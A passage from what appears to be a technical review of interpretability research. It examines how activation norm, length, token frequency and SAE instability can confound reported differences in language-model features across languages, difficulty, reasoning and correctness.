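These ratios depend on how different the swapped tokens are. The activations of two random tokens usually point in very different directions but may have similar norms, so swapping norms is often a small change. Naihin and Stambler also tested larger changes in norm, multiplying it by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared the effect with that of a random new direction. The new direction changed the output 2.2 times as much at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Direction matters more at all three layers, but a fivefold difference in norm between two sets of inputs would still affect a comparison between them.

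In models that use LayerNorm, the cosine score lost its advantage in the deep layers. On the test that removes one direction at a time, it beat the inner product for about 100% of features at layer 8 of Pythia-2.8B but only 40% at layer 24. Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B show similar declines. Naihin and Stambler suggest that subtracting the mean preserves some information related to the norm. This can't be the whole explanation, because LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, gives the same output when the vector is rescaled. The norm would also have to be correlated with something in the vector's direction, and they leave the question open. The inner product also did better for most features at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, which doesn't use LayerNorm.

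The probing gain has the broadest support of these results. In shorter runs it averaged 5.3 points in Qwen3-1.7B, 11.7 in Qwen3-4B and 9.2 in Qwen3-8B, and it was 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B. The 22-fold and 4.7-fold ratios come from one layer of Qwen3-8B, though Naihin and Stambler report the same general pattern elsewhere. The swap test covers only Qwen3-8B.

### Position in the text

Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs reconstruct later tokens less accurately, and suggested that activations at later positions contain more features. *Gemma Scope*, from the same year, reported that the error of residual-stream SAEs rises steeply over the first few tokens and then levels off. For SAEs trained on MLP outputs, the error peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

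This pattern would affect the 10-token and 40-token questions in the earlier example. Most of a short question's tokens fall in the steep part of the curve, while most of a long question's tokens fall in the flatter part. The long questions would therefore have a higher average error even if the SAE handled both kinds equally well at each position. Comparing tokens at the same position avoids this problem, unlike dividing by length.

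In Delisle and Tan's more recent test of longer contexts, the error outside the first principal component fell slightly between 128 and 2,049 tokens instead of rising. This is compatible with the earlier result because the steep part of the rise ends well before 128 tokens, and many tokens in the longest contexts came soon after the start of a new text.

Sun and colleagues found features with high firing rates whose values track a token's distance from the start of the context, the paragraph or the sentence. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the context occur throughout the model. Sun and colleagues argue that a model needs this information, for example to predict when a sentence will end.

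Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length from a feature that tracks position. If the feature's value equals the token's position, its mean is 5.5 over a 10-token question and 20.5 over a 40-token one. Matching on length equalises the features that track position in the context, but those that track position in the sentence can still differ if one set of texts has longer sentences. A difference in these features reflects the model's representation of position and isn't evidence of a difference in difficulty.

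### Features tied to particular tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured how closely features in the public RES-JB SAEs for GPT-2 small track specific tokens. They estimate that 35–45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. At layer 8, feeding the model one token at a time, preceded only by the begin-of-text marker, activated 76% of the features.

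SAEs reconstruct more common tokens with less error and fewer active features. One proposed explanation is that some short sequences in the SAE training text are more than a million times as frequent as others, so an SAE lowers its total error most by memorising the activations that recur most often.

In the running example, hard questions with rarer tokens could have more active features and larger errors just because of their vocabulary. The measurements cover isolated tokens in one small model, and the effect on error was weaker for pairs of tokens, so its size in full sentences is uncertain. Token rarity can't change the number of active features in a TopK SAE that always uses all k.

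Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to store one vector for each vocabulary token and add it to the SAE's output, so the features only need to represent what the context contributes. Their SAEs reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of the features still responded strongly to a single token on its own. The stored vectors also improved SAEs for Pythia-1.4B. Feature counts from such an SAE should depend less on vocabulary, so they would be a useful check on comparisons between topics or difficulty levels.

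A stricter definition gives far smaller numbers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined each feature's 20 strongest activations in six models. They counted a feature as single-token if one complete word accounted for at least 60% of these activations and the second-highest value was at least 30% below the highest. They report that 1.48% of features met this definition in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B, 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B and almost none in the Llama Scope SAEs.

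Cho and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing the count from all layers by the number of features in one layer, which overstates the share of all features. GPT-2's 364 single-token features are 1.48% of the 24,576 features in one layer but 0.12% of the features in all layers. Most of them are in the first layer. With the loosest thresholds, which also admit word fragments, the reported figure rises to 29.2%, or 2.4% of all features.

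The required gap between the two highest values can also exclude very clean detectors. A feature with the value 10 at every occurrence of "coffee" and 0 elsewhere has a gap of zero, so it fails. The near-absence of single-token features in Llama Scope also depends on the method. When Cho and colleagues instead compared the features' directions with the model's token embeddings, they found 2,872 single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.27% of the total. The definitions differ too much for these figures to refute the 35–45% estimate, which includes features that help reconstruct several common tokens.

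Cho and colleagues also deleted single-token features found by the embedding method and measured how the model's score for the corresponding word changed. In 178 of the 208 combinations of SAE and layer, the score fell significantly more than it did after they deleted other features of similar activation size. These features therefore reflect something the model uses, and they cause problems only when a researcher mistakes a difference in vocabulary for a difference in processing.

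This mistake is a particular risk for features with abstract labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features ranked highest in searches for reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. In the most extreme case, layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B, 30 tokens accounted for an average of 71% of a feature's activation. If a reasoning text contains more of those tokens, these features will be more active in it whether or not they have anything to do with reasoning.

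A feature's firing rate can also show that its label is misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature that is labelled as references to climate change but is active on more than 96% of tokens.

### Rare features and random seeds

Rare features are also less likely to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%.

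This difference affects counts of distinct features. If every feature fired independently at its group's average rate, an unstable feature would be 41% as likely as a stable one to appear in a 10-token input, but 62% as likely in a 400-token input. Longer texts therefore add a disproportionate number of features that another SAE trained on the same activations would not contain. A list of features unique to the longer texts may replicate poorly for this reason alone.

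Unstable features also have different descriptions from stable ones. Among features whose automatic descriptions predicted their activity well, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

Low frequency doesn't explain why the unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than made up for the difference in average firing rate. Deleting the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction far more.

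Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model, although the 50 most important features were the least likely to recur. That exception seems to contradict the result from Gerasimov and colleagues, but they deleted random samples from each group, so any particular 50 features would have little effect on their result.

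Gerasimov and colleagues measured firing rates in only that one layer of GPT-2 but counted unstable features in three models. With 16,384 features per SAE, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10, and from 4.2% at layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia-160M it was 13.6% at layer 4 and about 6% at layers 7 and 10. Larger dictionaries did not always reduce the unstable share. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, quadrupling the number of features raised it from 6.2% to 46.8%.

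## Differences reported between languages, difficulty levels, reasoning modes and correct answers

Norm, length and vocabulary can each create a difference between two sets of inputs. How the researchers chose their inputs and what they measured determine which of these could have produced a published result, so each comparison needs its own check.

### Lower-resource languages

Sin and colleagues compared SAE features in Gemma 2 2B across English and nine other languages. They reported that feature values were lower in languages with less training text, by 18% at the first layer, 26% at layer 6 and 20% at the last layer. For each feature, they took English phrases that activated it to at least 80% of its highest recorded value. They cut each phrase to a seven-token window around the peak, machine-translated it, and averaged the feature's values over the translations.

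Choosing phrases because they are among a feature's best English examples puts every other language at a disadvantage, because almost any rewording, even one in English, would activate the feature less. Some features also respond to particular English words. For example, a feature that detects "the" is zero on a Hindi translation, even if the model performs well in Hindi.

A Spanish translation keeps more of the English phrase than a Hindi one does, including the alphabet, names and many related words, although selection doesn't directly favour Spanish. The resource groups partly correspond to similarity to English. Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam, in the lower-resource group, use other scripts and have the weakest benchmark results. Indonesian and Catalan are in the same group but use the Latin alphabet, and on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they score 42.3% and 42.2%, ahead of Chinese (40.7%)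 and Russian (40.2%). Similarity to English could therefore account for some of what the study attributes to resources.

The published percentages also seem to understate the gap. Averaged over layers and features, the translations reach about 44% of the English value in the four other high-resource languages and 21% in the five lower-resource ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. The published layer gaps average 22.6%, so they appear to be percentage points of the English level. Relative to the other high-resource languages, the value in the lower-resource languages is about 52% lower.

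The effect of tokenisation depends on how the study reduced each phrase to one number, which the paper doesn't specify for the SAE analysis. If it took the mean, a translation with three times as many tokens would cut the value of a feature active on a single token by two-thirds. If it took the maximum, a longer translation would have more chances of a high value. The dataset stores maxima for the English sentences. If the study compared these maxima with means for the translations, the mismatch alone would produce a large gap.

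Norm is a less likely explanation for the largest gaps. The study used Gemma Scope's SAEs, which use JumpReLU, so a feature's value is roughly proportional to the norm once the feature is above its threshold. The lowest language averages are between 5% and 12% of the English value. Norm alone could produce them only if activations in those languages were about a tenth as long as the English ones, or short enough to push features below their thresholds. The English phrases are near each feature's maximum, so most features should be well above their thresholds. A smaller difference in norm could still contribute to the milder gaps, but Sin and colleagues report neither norms nor token counts by language.

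They report that the averaged residual-stream vectors of a phrase and its translation are similar, with cosines above 0.8 in the middle layers for most languages. They conclude that the SAE reveals a disparity that these cosines don't show. But the cosines need to be compared with those of unrelated phrases, which would also be high if all text shared a large component. This baseline could be high in Gemma 2 2B, because a single direction accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the middle layer when special tokens are included.

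Across languages, the activation gap correlates with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.95. Training data, translation quality and similarity to English probably all vary together across these languages, so nine or ten data points can't separate them. Sin and colleagues went further and fine-tuned the model to reduce the gap. Malayalam activations at layer 20 rose by 88%, but the benchmarks didn't follow:

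| Malayalam benchmark | Before | After | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.3% | 27.8% | 2,497 |
| MMLU | 29.1% | 25.1% | 12,414 |
| HellaSwag | 29.4% | 27.0% | 6,019 |

The gain on ARC-Challenge is about 36 questions, which chance could easily produce. The losses on the other two tests are too large to be chance, and MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing among four options. The training objective directly rewarded higher feature values, so the model could raise them without representing Malayalam any better. The result is evidence against the idea that low activation is what limits the model's performance.

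Translating the phrases back into English would be a useful control. If the back-translations also had low feature values, the loss would come from selection and translation. A second control would be to take the Hindi phrases that most activate each feature, translate them into English, and see whether the gap reverses.

### Harder questions and concentrated final vectors

Jin and colleagues found that the last layer's vector at the last token becomes more concentrated as questions get harder. Norm can't explain this directly, because multiplying the whole vector by a constant leaves its concentration unchanged. The frequency of the measured token is not a plausible explanation in the maths experiments either, because the prompts all end with the same instruction and the measurement always falls on the same kind of token.

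The effect on individual questions is small. The researchers drew 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a set of maths problems rated from about 1 to 10 for difficulty, and reported p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for Qwen2.5-7B. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to give such a p-value, and difficulty would then account for about 5% of the variation in concentration. They give exact correlations for two smaller models. The last column below shows how often the more concentrated of two random problems would also be the harder one, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions.

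| Model and layer | Correlation with difficulty | Variation explained | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.13 | 1.7% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.27 | 7.3% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.09 | 0.8% | 47% |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five difficulty levels, the reported correlations are above 0.89. They apparently use the average of each level, which removes most of the variation between problems. With 100 problems per level, a correlation of 0.27 across individual problems would become about 0.94 after averaging, and one of 0.13 would become about 0.80. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, but only the correlations across individual problems measure how much a vector reveals about a given question.

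The table also shows that the relation reverses at layer 8. Jin and colleagues chose the last layer because the trend is clearest there, and they asked for answers without written reasoning because the pattern is less stable with it. They disclose both choices, but these limit the finding to one layer and one way of prompting.

Two of the four kinds of difficulty directly lengthen the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers added five or ten wrong options to multiple-choice questions that already had ten. They describe this as isolating difficulty because the question stays the same, but the extra options add tokens and widen the range of possible answer letters. Adding ten absurd options would lengthen the prompt about as much but hardly make the question harder. In another experiment, they increased the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Concentration rose in the final layers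 and hardly changed in the middle ones. Because they manipulated length, this experiment can't show whether difficulty has a separate effect. The paper reports no length-matched comparison for either experiment, or for the maths problems, where harder questions may also be longer.

Length is a poor explanation for the fourth kind of difficulty, conflict with what the model has learned, because the researchers changed only a word or two in a true statement. For example, they changed a statement to say that an equation shows the equality of "9" expressions instead of "two". In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of the squared norm in the largest 5% of coordinates rose by about 0.06, and it also rose in larger models.

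This experiment has a different confounder. The published prompt asks the model to reply "True" if the statement is correct and "False" if it isn't, so original statements should get "True" and altered ones "False". The model converts the last layer's vector into its next word, so the two groups may differ simply because vectors that lead to "False" are more concentrated than vectors that lead to "True". Asking in half the prompts whether the statement is wrong would separate the effect of the statement's correctness from the effect of the reply.

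Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with either length or difficulty as the main cause. They put different contexts before a simple question about the colour of a mango and measured Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Context before the question | Share in the largest 5% of coordinates |
|---|---|
| A related true sentence | 57% |
| An unrelated true sentence | 58% |
| A false sentence | 60% |
| One random word | 76% |

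The single random word gives the shortest prompt and by far the most concentrated vector, so concentration doesn't always rise with length. The word also doesn't make the question noticeably harder. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to distance from the training text, since a lone word before a question is an unusual input. This explanation fits better than difficulty, but it means an odd prompt format can have three times the effect of a factual conflict on concentration.

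### The training experiment

The strongest support for this explanation comes from models that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact links two invented entities by a relation, such as "Q1 P5 Q2", and the model learns to predict the second entity. The easy facts appeared in the training data, while the model had to infer the hard ones from rules. Length varies only with the number of digits, so it can hardly matter.

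After 2,500 training steps, the largest model (1.34 billion parameters) had 29.6% of the squared norm in its largest 5% of coordinates on the easy facts, 29.8% on the medium ones and 30.1% on the hard ones. Its accuracy was 81%, 63% and 38%, respectively. The shares were in the same order at two earlier checkpoints, with gaps of about half a point. Smaller models showed no consistent order.

This is evidence that the pattern can arise without a difference in length, although half a point is much less than the six points in the conflict experiment. The values are also close to what an unstructured vector would give. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, the largest 5% would hold about 28%.

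The hard facts follow from rules with one or two steps, while the medium ones need at least three. The short rules are harder because they often allow several valid answers to a query. The experiment therefore links concentration to unfamiliar and ambiguous queries, not to longer reasoning.

Over training, concentration rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% and then fell back to 27.8%, while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model first selects a few useful coordinates and later spreads familiar inputs over many. They also prove a two-phase pattern, but for the average absolute size of the coordinates, which depends on norm. Halving the vector (2, 2, 2, 2) halves this average without making the vector more concentrated. The proof's first phase also relies on weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks a model's parameters, but the researchers trained their models without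 it. The proof therefore doesn't explain the observed curve, and it doesn't compare easy inputs with hard ones.

As a practical test, they used concentration to choose worked examples of matching difficulty for each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method. Matching the examples on length could also explain this difference of seven problems.

### Norm as a signal of reasoning

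In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study activation norm as a signal rather than treating it as a confound. They trained an SAE for every layer of several models and compared responses that reason step by step with responses that answer directly. In each layer, they labeled the five features whose average value increased most "reasoning features". Both the values of these features and the norm rise sharply in about the last quarter of the layers.

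Their theorem connects the two. It assumes that the SAE's directions are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, and that the SAE reconstructs activations well. Pythagoras's theorem then makes the squared norm approximately equal to the sum of the squared feature values. It also assumes that the average activation of a reasoning response is the average activation of a direct response plus a perpendicular reasoning component. If Δ is the difference between the squared norms of the two averages, then, apart from small errors,

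√Δ ≤ total increase in the reasoning features ≤ √k × √Δ

where k is the number of reasoning features active.

This argument applies to any added feature, whether it represents logical deduction, French or semicolons. Suppose one text activates two features with values 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. A second text activates the same two features with the same values and a third with the value 12, so its norm is 13. The square root of 13² − 5² is 12, the value of the added feature.

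The theorem also assumes that reasoning adds to the activation without replacing anything. If the second text activated the third feature at 4 and switched off the feature that had been at 4, its norm would still be 5. Direct answers could also have features that reasoning lacks, such as ones for formatting, and if those were large enough, reasoning would lower the norm.

Zhang and colleagues tested some of these assumptions. In the late layers, the base and reasoning components had norms of 186 and 117 and a cosine of 0.057, so they are nearly perpendicular and their sum is about 21% longer than the base component alone. This difference between the two kinds of response is real, but it is an empirical finding that the theorem assumes. The bound is also loose if many features take part. Zhang and colleagues identified 668 reasoning features, and with k = 668 the upper limit is 26 times the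 lower one.

The theorem concerns the norm of the average vector, but the plots show the average of the norms. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have norm 5, while their average, (3, 0), has norm 3. If a response's token vectors point in different directions, their average can therefore have a small norm even if every token has a large one. Response length also affects this comparison, because averaging over fewer tokens leaves more random variation in the average, which tends to increase its norm.

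### Correlation across layers

Across layers, the rank correlation between norm and the reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88 in four models. Both quantities grow with depth, because the residual stream accumulates updates and a feature's value in a ReLU SAE grows with the norm of the SAE's input. We would therefore expect a high correlation even if neither quantity responded to reasoning. Layer number would probably correlate with the reasoning features about as well.

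Shared growth with depth also explains why the rival measurements did badly. One that Zhang and colleagues compared with norm was the entropy of the next-word prediction at each layer, which had correlations between −0.62 and −0.72. Entropy generally falls with depth because the model's prediction becomes more definite towards the output. The comparison therefore mostly separates quantities that rise with depth from those that fall.

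They report that the late rise in norm was stable when they changed the SAE's size, training and sparsity. A model's activation norms don't depend on the SAE, so this part of the check couldn't have failed.

Comparing norms within one layer removes depth as a confound, but not vocabulary. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, tokens in reasoning responses had consistently larger norms than tokens in direct answers. However, reasoning responses also contain more connectives such as "if", "but" and "so", which are among the tokens with the largest norms in late layers. Comparing the same word in both kinds of response would show whether the difference in norm comes from the reasoning or the vocabulary.

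In the last quarter of the layers, norm also correlated with the entropy of the model's final prediction, with coefficients between 0.52 and 0.67. The researchers count this as support because uncertain predictions often occur at critical steps in reasoning. Alternatively, a higher norm may serve to make the model less confident about the next token, in which case norm would track uncertainty in any kind of text.

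Zhang and colleagues also argue that training makes large updates on tokens the model predicts poorly, such as rare or ambiguous ones, and that these updates tend to increase the norm. By this account, a text with unusual vocabulary would have large norms with or without reasoning.

Results from Jin and colleagues also suggest that norm isn't a general measure of difficulty. They found that the average absolute size of the last layer's coordinates falls on harder maths problems, with correlations of −0.38 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.08 in Qwen2.5-3B. This average would also fall if the activation became concentrated in fewer coordinates, so the norm itself may not have fallen. Still, there is no sign of the increase we would expect if norm simply rose with difficulty. The results may differ from those in *The Tell-Tale Norm* partly because Jin and colleagues measured the end of the question, while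 that paper covers the response.

### Suppressing tokens with large norms

The interventions are more informative than the correlations. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the largest-norm activations in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1 and compared the effect with that of scaling the activations of random tokens in the same way. The next layer normalises its input, so it receives almost the same vector as it would without the scaling. But what later layers add is ten times as large relative to the scaled activation.

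The table shows accuracy after suppressing 0.5% of the tokens in each of these layers. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The Llama model is a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | No suppression | Random tokens | Large-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 90.0% | 88.3% | 48.7% |
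| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 58.8% | 53.3% | 28.8% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.3% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama 8B, GPQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 50.3% |

In the Qwen models, tokens with large norms clearly matter more than random ones, but this doesn't show that they matter for reasoning in particular. In the researchers' example, suppressing 91 large-norm tokens out of 2,048 left the model unable to write coherent text, and it produced fragments and repeated symbols. Suppressing 271 random tokens gave a garbled response that still reached the right answer.

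Massive activations could explain much of this. The extreme tokens that Delisle and Tan found in Qwen3-8B make up about 0.8% of the text, close to the proportion suppressed here, and altering such activations can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B has few of them after the first token, which fits the near-absence of an effect in the Llama 8B model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model families differ because Llama models separate reasoning from other processing only in their last few layers. But the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost five points on GSM8K at the same setting and none with random tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend only on the family. To help decide between the explanations, researchers could leave out the extreme tokens, suppress the largest norms among the rest, and measure prediction on ordinary text as well as accuracy on maths.

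### Using norm to improve answers

The researchers also used norm to improve performance. One method runs a layer again on its own output whenever the norm is unusually high for that response. In Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy from 60% to 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and from 67.9% to 71.7% on MMLU-Pro, a much larger test of knowledge and reasoning.

A second method adds an earlier large-norm activation from the same response to the current one. It reached 71.2% on MMLU-Pro, higher than steering with SAE features (70.6%) and than versions based on entropy (68.6%) or the probability of the chosen token (69.4%). Norm is therefore a useful guide to where an intervention helps. However, the methods lowered accuracy on short factual questions in NQ-Open from 28.8% to about 25.2%, which the researchers attribute to unnecessary analysis.

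Their third method generates several responses and selects one by its norms. The formula in the main text sums the norms over all tokens and the middle and late layers. If every token had the same norm, the method would choose the longest response. Zhang and colleagues also tested a score that counts unusually large norms and divides the count by the number of tokens. Both versions solved 66.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, and on MMLU-Pro the sum reached 72.1% and the length-corrected count 71.4%. A preference for long responses is therefore unlikely to fully explain the method's results.

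The total norm per response was two to three times as high on AIME and GPQA as on the grade-school maths tests. The researchers attribute this to longer responses and conclude that norm is not a complete measure of reasoning.

### Graphs of correct and incorrect steps

Zhao and colleagues used attribution graphs to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, built a graph for each reasoning step, and pruned it to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then gave a classifier statistics including the number of remaining features, the features' values and influence, graph density, and the probability and entropy of the model's prediction.

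The table gives the chance that the classifier scores a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The baselines include measures of the model's confidence, measures of how activations change from layer to layer, and probes on the step's average activation.

| Task | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% |
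| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% |

The classifier ranks arithmetic steps impressively well, but that doesn't make it a reliable detector, because errors are rare in these datasets. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

Sequence length affects these statistics because the transcoders use TopK, which activates a fixed number of features per token. Before pruning, the total number of active features is therefore proportional to the number of tokens, and a higher total can't mean that the model used more features per token. With 100 features per token in each of 32 layers, each additional token adds 3,200 active features. Pruning weakens this link to length but probably doesn't remove it, because the graph for a longer sequence still starts with more features.

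Correct and incorrect steps could differ in length, because calculations with larger numbers take more tokens and are harder. Later steps also follow more text, which may contain a mistake that carries over. The main comparison has no baseline classifier that receives only the number of tokens and the step's position, so we can't tell how much of the 92.5% depends on the structure of the graph.

Two of the results bear on the question, but neither settles it. The probes on average activations scored only about 54% on arithmetic. They should have done better if length separated correct from incorrect steps very well and the averages contained information about length. Zhao and colleagues also found that the signs of an error differ greatly between tasks. They suggest that models fail in different ways at different tasks, but the relation between length and mistakes could also vary by task.

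They also corrected some mistakes by changing individual transcoder features, which is causal evidence that the features contributed to those mistakes. This evidence doesn't validate the graph-wide statistics, because a feature can cause an error whether or not graphs of incorrect steps tend to be denser.

Graph size could also explain some, but not all, of the differences Guo and colleagues found between correct and incorrect answers to questions with retrieved documents. Comparing graphs with the same number of nodes would show which differences remain. Zhao and colleagues' classifier could be tested in the same way on steps of equal length and position.

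## Experiments that change one property of the input

Texts in two languages differ in many ways at once, as do right and wrong answers, and a researcher can only adjust for those differences afterwards. Writing inputs that differ in one chosen property avoids many of these confounds. For example, if word frequency changes while the task stays the same, the task can't explain a difference in the measurement.

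### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues used this design to test whether a model's circuit depends on how common the words in the prompt are. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target, so the model only needs to copy what followed those five words the first time.

Each prompt contains 16 different words from one frequency band, a set of words with similar frequencies in the training text of the Pythia models. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase, single-token words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. A further band, the rarest, had only 97 qualifying words, so they analysed it separately. A control condition mixes the four bands in proportion to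 natural frequency.

They extracted the circuits with an automated search called ACDC, which tests each connection by replacing its value with the value from a corrupted prompt. In the corrupted prompt, random words from the same band replace the five repeated words. The researchers used the control condition to set the cut-off for dropping connections, then applied the same cut-off to every band. They extracted 75 circuits in total, from five models, five conditions and three sets of prompts per condition.

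In the four larger models, rarer words gave larger circuits. Pythia-410M kept 4.9% of its connections in the lowest-frequency band and 4.1% in the highest, and Pythia-1.4B kept 3.2% and 2.5%. The low-frequency circuits were therefore about 20% and 28% larger, although both models copied at least 92.9% of the targets correctly in every band.

The circuits also contain different connections. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band extracted on different sets of prompts. Across the five models, the gap between these two figures ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence of different mechanisms. Frequency has a statistically reliable effect on which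 connections the search keeps, but most of the disagreement between two circuits appears without any change in frequency.

### Testing each circuit on the other words

If some connections were specialised for rare words, they should help more with rare words than with common ones. To test this, Makou and colleagues started from a core of connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four.

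| Model | Gain on own condition, points | Gain on other conditions, points | Gain from random connections, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The supposedly specialised connections helped the other conditions 81–97% as much as their own. They were also not essential, because in every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but function in nearly the same way.

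The remaining advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on a circuit's own condition is statistically significant in every model. The researchers attribute it to the way they disable connections, because it disappears when they set the values to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted prompt. This is convincing for Pythia-160M, where the added connections still gained 12.7 points on both kinds of condition after zeroing. In the three largest models, however, zeroing reduced all the gains to less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. When the researchers used average values instead, the advantage in those three models grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points but was not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

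Circuits also transferred better from rare words to common words than in the other direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on words from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands reached 71.7% on words from the lower ones. The researchers' explanation is that the low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the high-frequency ones. A circuit extracted on common words can therefore perform poorly on rare words even if the model copies both in the same way.

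In a second test, the researchers copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of one prompt into another prompt from a different band and checked whether the model now produced the first prompt's target. At the best layer, the four larger models did so 96–98% of the time, within half a percentage point of the rate for swaps between prompts in the same band.

The swap is weaker evidence than the transfer test because the best layers were late, between layer 13 of 16 and layer 23 of 24. By then the vector may already represent the chosen word. If it does, the swap would succeed regardless of how the model found that word.

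The experiment did find one difference in the unmodified models, which settled on their final prediction later for low-frequency words. The researchers converted each layer's vector into a provisional prediction and recorded when it settled on the final one. This happened 78–90% of the way through the layers for low-frequency words and 61–72% of the way through for high-frequency words. They don't know why. Any study that compares two sets of inputs layer by layer could show this delay if one set has rarer words, even when both sets pose the same task.

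### Length, a second task and a positive control

The researchers also shortened the prompt in Pythia-160M from 21 tokens to 11 by removing the ten words between the target and the repetition. Circuits for the short and long prompts had an overlap of 0.539, slightly below the 0.557 between frequency bands. The circuits kept an average of 96.7% of their accuracy when tested on the other length. In this model, changing the length altered the circuit about as much as changing the frequency did, and again had little effect on accuracy.

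Finding no functional difference is informative only if the tests can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small models on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not table lookup, and disabling MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

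The same extraction and transfer tests gave a very different result for these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two almost entirely separate mechanisms. Two mechanisms that share most of their parts would be harder to detect, and large pretrained models may well have such mechanisms.

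In a second task, the Pythia models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Connections specific to one frequency band again transferred well, at 94–99%. But rare subjects did not consistently give larger circuits, and in four of the five models, transfer was now better from high to low frequency than the reverse. So a researcher comparing the easy and hard questions in the earlier example couldn't correct for vocabulary by assuming that rare words always enlarge a circuit.

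Pooling models creates a much larger spurious effect than frequency does. Across all five Pythia models, a circuit's relative size correlated at 0.96 with the share of its connections common to all conditions, but the correlation within individual models averaged 0.01. Smaller models have relatively larger circuits, and a larger share of those circuits' connections is common to all conditions, so the pooled correlation only reflects differences between models.

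All of these results concern connections between whole attention heads and MLPs in one family of models. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so it can't detect when two bands use the same connection at different positions. Nobody has repeated the test on circuits made of SAE or transcoder features. The attribution graphs that other researchers have used to compare correct and incorrect answers could therefore depend on word frequency in ways this experiment doesn't measure.

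### An overlap that depends on how ties are broken

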